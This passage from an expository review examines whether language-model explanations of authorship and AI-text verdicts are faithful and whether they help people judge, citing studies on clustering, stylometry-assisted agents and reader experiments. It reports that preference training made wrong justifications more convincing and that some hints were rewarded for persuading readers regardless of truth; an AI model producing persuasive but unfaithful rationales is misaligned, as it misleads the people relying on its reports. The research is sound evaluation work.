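Another approach still uses a neural network to attribute texts, but has a language model describe what the network has learned. LUAR and similar networks turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in a space where texts by one author should lie close together. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) label regions of this space. They averaged the embeddings of each author in a collection of forum posts and grouped similar authors into clusters.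 They then had Llama-3-8B describe the style of every training document, and shortened and merged the descriptions into 1,470 features, from "passive voice" to "mathematical equations". For each cluster, they compared how often each feature appeared with how often it appeared in the whole training set.

To explain a new text, the system finds the nearest clusters and reports their features, which come from descriptions of other people's texts. The explanation may therefore mention rhetorical questions because authors in those clusters ask them, even if the writer never has. Human raters found the reported features only somewhat more apt than those of the least similar cluster, with average scores of 2.41 and 2.10 out of 3.

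The main evidence for the method is the correlation between two sets of similarity scores for the same pairs of texts, one computed from the original embeddings and the other only from each text's similarity to the clusters. The correlation was 0.79, against 0.23 to 0.56 for three simpler methods. This shows that the clusters preserve much of the information in the original embeddings, but it doesn't test the style descriptions, because the calculation never uses them. Shuffling the descriptions among the clusters would leave the correlation at 0.79. Alshomary and colleagues say that they did not evaluate whether the explanations are faithful to the network's predictions.

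The descriptions also mostly leave out topic, because the researchers asked Llama only for attributes of writing style. Yet they found that distances between authors on the map were related to differences in topic as well as style, though more closely to style. If two texts are close together because both are about board games, the explanation will still consist mostly of stylistic features.

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) presents an interactive tool that lets users choose which region of the map to explain. The tool flattens the map to two dimensions and shows a mystery author, three candidates and a background of other authors. When a user zooms in, GPT-4o reads texts by up to ten authors in that region and describes the style features they share, while Gram2vec lists the region's grammatical features. The tool then highlights examples of both in the texts. A program finds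 the examples of grammatical features, and GPT-4o finds the others.

In their case study, the mystery author and the predicted candidate lie close together, and the tool attributes this to exclamation marks, expressions of uncertainty and direct address to the reader, all of which appear in the texts. But both people also write about software and Google products, while the other candidates write about films, graphics cards and racism. The researchers who developed the network tried to make it favour style over content, so the topic may not have mattered, but the highlighted exclamation marks don't show whether it did.

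The explanation can also change with the region a user selects. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that IXAM's explanations may be unfaithful and that the flattened map is only an estimate. They suggest editing the texts and checking whether the prediction changes, which would test the explanations directly.

### Giving a language model the measurements

A language model can also receive measurements of a text before it judges who wrote it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes SALA, a system built to find out how easily a model could identify who wrote a news article. A program calculates figures such as average word length, sentence length and the number of punctuation marks. GPT-4.1 adds a summary of the writing style, then uses all this to judge how likely it is that two articles have the same author, or that an article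 matches an author's profile.

SALA reached an F1 score of 0.827 in deciding whether a particular journalist had written an article, using 500 sample articles per author. GPT-4.1 scored 0.681 when it analysed style directly, without the measurements. With only ten samples per author, the scores were 0.674 and 0.654, so the measurements helped much more when they came from many articles.

Zhang and Zhang also gave the model one kind of information at a time. With more than one target, it had to name the right journalist:

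| Information given | 1 target author | 3 target authors | 10 target authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary figures | 0.728 | 0.524 | 0.298 |
| Sentence, punctuation and grammar figures | 0.620 | 0.446 | 0.308 |
| The model's own summary of style | 0.654 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| Everything | 0.827 | 0.595 | 0.363 |

The summary of style did reasonably well with one target but very badly with three or ten. "Formal and objective" may distinguish one journalist from an average colleague, but it fits too many journalists to tell ten of them apart. This is some of the most direct evidence that the descriptions language models tend to write distinguish authors less well than counts do. The comparison somewhat favors the counts, since each group of figures contains four measurements and the summary is a single item. Some of the figures, such as the total number of punctuation marks, also grow with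 the length of an article, so they may partly reflect whether a journalist writes short reports or long features.

SALA's calculated figures are reproducible if the model copies them correctly, but that doesn't guarantee that the model relied on them. The example prompt also includes no background figures to show whether a difference in word length is large or trivial.

One experiment comes close to testing whether the stated reasons are faithful. The system identified the features that had made an author recognisable, turned them into advice and had a model rewrite the articles using that advice. SALA's F1 score fell from 0.827 to 0.561, whereas ordinary paraphrasing reduced it only to 0.762. This suggests that the reasons contained some information about what had led to the verdicts. But the score may have fallen further because the guided rewriting changed the articles more than paraphrasing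 did. A better comparison would have used equally extensive rewriting based on the reasons given for another author. Each rewrite also changed many features at once, so the experiment can't show whether any single reason was faithful.

Such a system could also supply each feature's frequency in a background corpus. The model could then write that neither passage has a comma and that only one in fifty comparable passages lacks commas, instead of "neither text uses commas". If the figures were correct, that sentence would be grounded, and readers could judge how diagnostic the feature is. For it to be faithful as well, the designers would have to calculate the verdict from the same figures and use the model only to put them into words.

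## Do the explanations help people judge authorship?

An explanation helps a reader if it makes them more likely to accept a right verdict and to reject a wrong one. An explanation that makes the reader accept every verdict can look just as helpful. For example, a reader who is right 60% of the time alone would reach 90% by accepting every verdict from a model that is right 90% of the time, but would catch none of the model's errors. Researchers can tell whether explanations improve judgment or just increase acceptance only if they show people enough wrong verdicts.

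### As many wrong predictions as right ones

Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Author?*, tested this with 95 people recruited online. Each participant read a short post and a writing sample from each of two people, then decided which of them had written the post. All three texts came from the same document, so the topic was little help in telling the writers apart. After answering alone, participants saw a language model's prediction and could change their answers. The prediction was right in five of the ten trials, so always following it would have scored 50%, no better than guessing.

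One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw a stylistic rationale that Qwen2.5-14B had written using the PromptAV prompt. A third saw two rewrites of the mystery post. Llama-3-8B had described each candidate's style and then reworded the post to match it. Matching the real author's style should take fewer changes, so readers could compare the two rewrites to judge who wrote the post. The fourth group saw both the rationale and the rewrites.

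Neither kind of explanation improved overall accuracy. In every group, participants did slightly better after right predictions and worse after wrong ones. Their confidence rose significantly in both cases, most of all in the two groups that saw rationales. After wrong predictions, accuracy fell most in the group that saw both kinds of explanation, and that drop was statistically significant.

The researchers also counted how often people changed a wrong answer after a right prediction, and how often they kept a right answer after a wrong one. They published these results as proportions, which match whole numbers of trials if 23 people saw both explanations and 24 were in each of the other groups:

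| Shown with the prediction | Wrong answers corrected after a right prediction | Right answers kept after a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 of 120 (0.108) | 56 of 120 (0.467) |
| Rationale | 17 of 120 (0.142) | 59 of 120 (0.492) |
| Rewrites | 15 of 120 (0.125) | 65 of 120 (0.542) |
| Both | 18 of 115 (0.157) | 37 of 115 (0.322) |

Bao and colleagues conclude that one explanation works better than two or none, and they consider rewrites promising. But the rationale group corrected only four more answers than the prediction-only group and kept only three more right answers. Even the rewrite group's lead of nine kept answers could easily be due to chance. Groups that started with more right answers also had more to keep, which affects the last column. The low figure for the group that saw both explanations is more convincing, because that group's accuracy also fell.

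People who saw both explanations also reported the largest fall in mental effort and time pressure, perhaps because they took the shortcut of trusting the model. The selection of trials may have encouraged such trust. The researchers kept only trials in which a model that read the rationales and a model that read the rewrites chose the same author. When the prediction was wrong, both models had chosen the same wrong person, so the two explanations may well have seemed to confirm each other.

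The model was also much less accurate when it gave explanations than when it simply answered. On 60 tasks, Qwen2.5-14B was right 91.6% of the time when asked directly and 56.7% of the time with PromptAV. All six models in the comparison did better when asked directly than with PromptAV or LIP. Bao and colleagues used PromptAV because direct answers came without reasons to show people. The lower accuracy didn't affect how often participants saw wrong predictions, because the researchers had fixed that share at half. But anyone using these models in practice would have had to choose between more accurate answers and written reasons.

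The participants were crowdworkers with little at stake, and a professional examiner might be more careful.

### Why greater agreement isn't greater accuracy

The annotator study by Alshomary and colleagues seems more encouraging. They tested the explanations from their latent-space method, which describe the style of the author clusters nearest to a text. Annotators saw one document and three candidates, and had to find the candidate by the same author. Four annotators worked in two pairs, and each pair did the same 20 tasks. Half of the 40 tasks came with explanations, for which ChatGPT had turned lists of style features into a short description. These are the annotators' accuracies on the tasks that the attribution model got right:

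| Annotator | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

With explanations, the annotators' average accuracy rose from 57% to 77%. But the table leaves out the one-fifth of tasks on which the model chose the wrong candidate. The annotators failed on those too, with and without explanations. The researchers conclude that the explanations either had no effect on those tasks or misled people.

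Leaving these tasks out matters because the explanations come from the model's own map of writing styles. Texts that are close together on the map get similar descriptions, so a reader who matches descriptions will choose the candidate the model placed nearest the document, whether or not that candidate is the right one. An explanation that only passed on the model's choice would therefore also raise accuracy on the tasks the model got right.

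Counting the excluded tasks as failures lowers the averages to about 46% without explanations and 62% with them. That is still an improvement, but the model was right 80% of the time, so annotators would have done better by adopting its answers. The figures are also very rough, because each annotator did only 20 tasks and one answer could change a figure in the table by ten points or more. The tasks with explanations were also different from those without, and may have been easier.

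Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.03 to 0.45:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the annotators chose each of the three candidates equally often, this means they agreed on about 35% of tasks without explanations and 63% with them. This is evidence that the explanations influenced people's decisions, as Alshomary and colleagues say, but not that the decisions were better. Two people who read the same description will tend to make the same choice, whether it is right or wrong. If both always followed the model, their kappa would be 1 but their accuracy would be 80%, because they would agree on the wrong candidate in the other 20% of tasks.

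In the later study of IXAM, the interactive tool that highlights features in the texts, Alshomary and colleagues asked three graduate students to judge whether a model's predictions were right. Each did five tasks with fixed descriptions and then five with IXAM, and two predictions in each set were wrong. One student's accuracy rose, another's fell and the third's stayed the same. When the prediction was wrong, the students' confidence averaged 4.3 out of 5 with the fixed descriptions but 3.2 with IXAM. When it was right, they were more confident with IXAM. Perhaps they could see that the highlighted passages didn't support the wrong predictions. But there were only six wrong predictions per method, and all three students used IXAM second, after a demonstration by one of the researchers.

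### Can readers find the error?

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a justification lets a reader detect a wrong answer. The tasks were mathematics and factual questions, where the right answer is known and a reader can check at least some of the steps. In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates judged a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference is too small to show that justifications did harm, but they clearly didn't help much.

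For larger tests, the researchers used three small language models as readers. They divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the reader had judged it correctly without the justification. They then measured the reader's accuracy in each group after it saw the justification, and averaged the four results. A reader that accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model giving the answers is.

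Models that answered more questions correctly tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed the open model Tulu 3.1 through its training, looking at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that readers had accepted before seeing the justification. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, the share that readers caught once they saw the justification fell from 0.717 to 0.602. They suggest that this training made bad justifications more fluent and removed signs of error.

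Adding new information helped. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer or more professional style didn't reliably help, and neither did making uncertain answers sound less confident.

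Style rationales are probably harder to check than mathematical ones. The rationale for a wrong mathematical answer usually contains a faulty step. But a careful reader may find no error in a style rationale for a wrong verdict, because the two texts don't show how common their shared habits are among other writers.

In *ExaGPT*, Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) supplied outside examples for a related task, detecting AI text. For each phrase in a text, their detector shows similar phrases from known human and AI texts. Four people judged whether the detector's verdicts were right, and half of the verdicts were wrong. They judged correctly 61.5% of the time with these examples, compared with 47.9% to 57.3% with three other kinds of evidence. The lead over the next best kind was only four judgements out of 96.

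### Explanations trained on readers' decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write explanations that lead people to the right answer. Their main task was also detecting AI text. They used Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and versions that GPT-5.4 wrote from summaries of those posts. The explanations gave hints about what to look for, such as slang or em dashes, but no verdict.

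In the first stage, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with hints from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Qwen 3.6, simulating a reader with the same hints, was right 76.4% of the time, so a model is a poor substitute for a person when testing explanations. The volunteers tended to follow the hints. On AI texts, they were right 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested an AI writer and 37.3% when the hints suggested a human.

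The researchers used these decisions to train a small program that predicts how people will answer. They then trained Qwen 3.6 to write hints that, according to this program, would lead people to the right answer. In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions in seven randomly assigned groups. Here are the estimated accuracies for five of the groups, in per cent:

| Hints | All texts | Human texts | AI texts |
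|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen without extra training | 51.2 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen trained on people's preferences | 54.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen trained to classify texts itself | 54.7 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen trained on people's decisions | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.8 |

In a separate comparison, people preferred the preference-trained hints to the original ones 62.2% of the time. Yet on AI texts, readers were no more accurate with these hints than with none. The hints trained on decisions were much more useful. The method also raised accuracy in guessing the party of speakers in the US Congress, from 50.7% without hints to 61.7%.

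It is less clear that these hints taught anyone to recognise AI writing. The same words can support either verdict, depending on how an explanation describes them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations*, one AI text includes the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, suggesting AI, or as informal and emotional, suggesting a person. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes similar reversals by AI models judging literary style. Some praised a feature under one authorship label and criticised it when the researchers swapped the labels.

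The hints trained on decisions pointed towards AI for 81.4% of AI texts, compared with less than 40% for every other method. Readers may therefore have improved mainly because the hints pointed the right way more often. The training rewarded hints that the program predicted would lead to right answers. It didn't check whether a hint was true, or whether the feature it mentioned separates AI writing from human writing. Readers may have been no better at noticing when a hint pointed the wrong way.

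The version of Qwen trained to classify texts was right 85.6% of the time, far more often than any group of readers. Showing readers its answers might have helped them more than any of the hints did. The researchers withheld those answers because they wanted readers to make up their own minds, so the experiment can't show whether answers help more than hints.

### What an examiner can check

A forensic examiner can check a rationale's claims against the texts, estimate likelihood ratios for the shared habits and, with access to the model, run intervention tests. But the examiner can't tell from the rationale how often the model is wrong about texts like these.

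Courts need that error rate. Mikros argues that authorship methods need empirical validation, clearly described error rates and transparent reporting, and that validation should measure error and bias across populations. An error rate measured in one setting, such as English film reviews, may not hold in another, such as threatening messages in Greek. In one comparison he cites, the same people wrote about the same topics in both languages, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English.

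An average can also hide large differences between people, so a system with a low overall error rate may still often mistake a particular suspect's style for other people's. In *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian ask whether every candidate runs the same risk of a false match. They measure how often a system ranks each person among those most likely to have written texts that the person didn't write.

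If an examiner reads the model's rationale before reaching a conclusion, the examiner and the model need to be validated together. The crowdworkers in *Who's the Author?* became less accurate after wrong predictions, so the model's error rate alone wouldn't describe their decisions. None of these reader studies tested professional forensic examiners. It would be sensible for examiners to record their own judgement before they see the model's. This wouldn't stop the model from influencing them, but it would show when they had changed their minds.

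Universities and publishers face the same problem with less formal rules. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. The writer was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* asked only a few months too early, because the best models now detect AI text about as well as specialised detectors. In their tests, Gemini 4 Carbon mistook the prose of only one of 9,687 human documents for AI writing.

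That result is a reason to take such a model's verdict on whether AI wrote a text seriously, at least for similar texts. It doesn't validate the model's explanation or cover verdicts about which person wrote something. An accused student who shows that a cited feature is absent has refuted one reason for the verdict, but the verdict may still be right.

*Show, Don't TELL* (2026), which presents an AI-text detector that explains its verdicts, argues that all detectors can fail and need human oversight. It also suggests that people could learn from the explanations to detect AI text better themselves. Until they do, a disciplinary panel that only reads the explanation and finds it reasonable adds very little oversight. The volunteers who read hints from three leading models were right about half the time.
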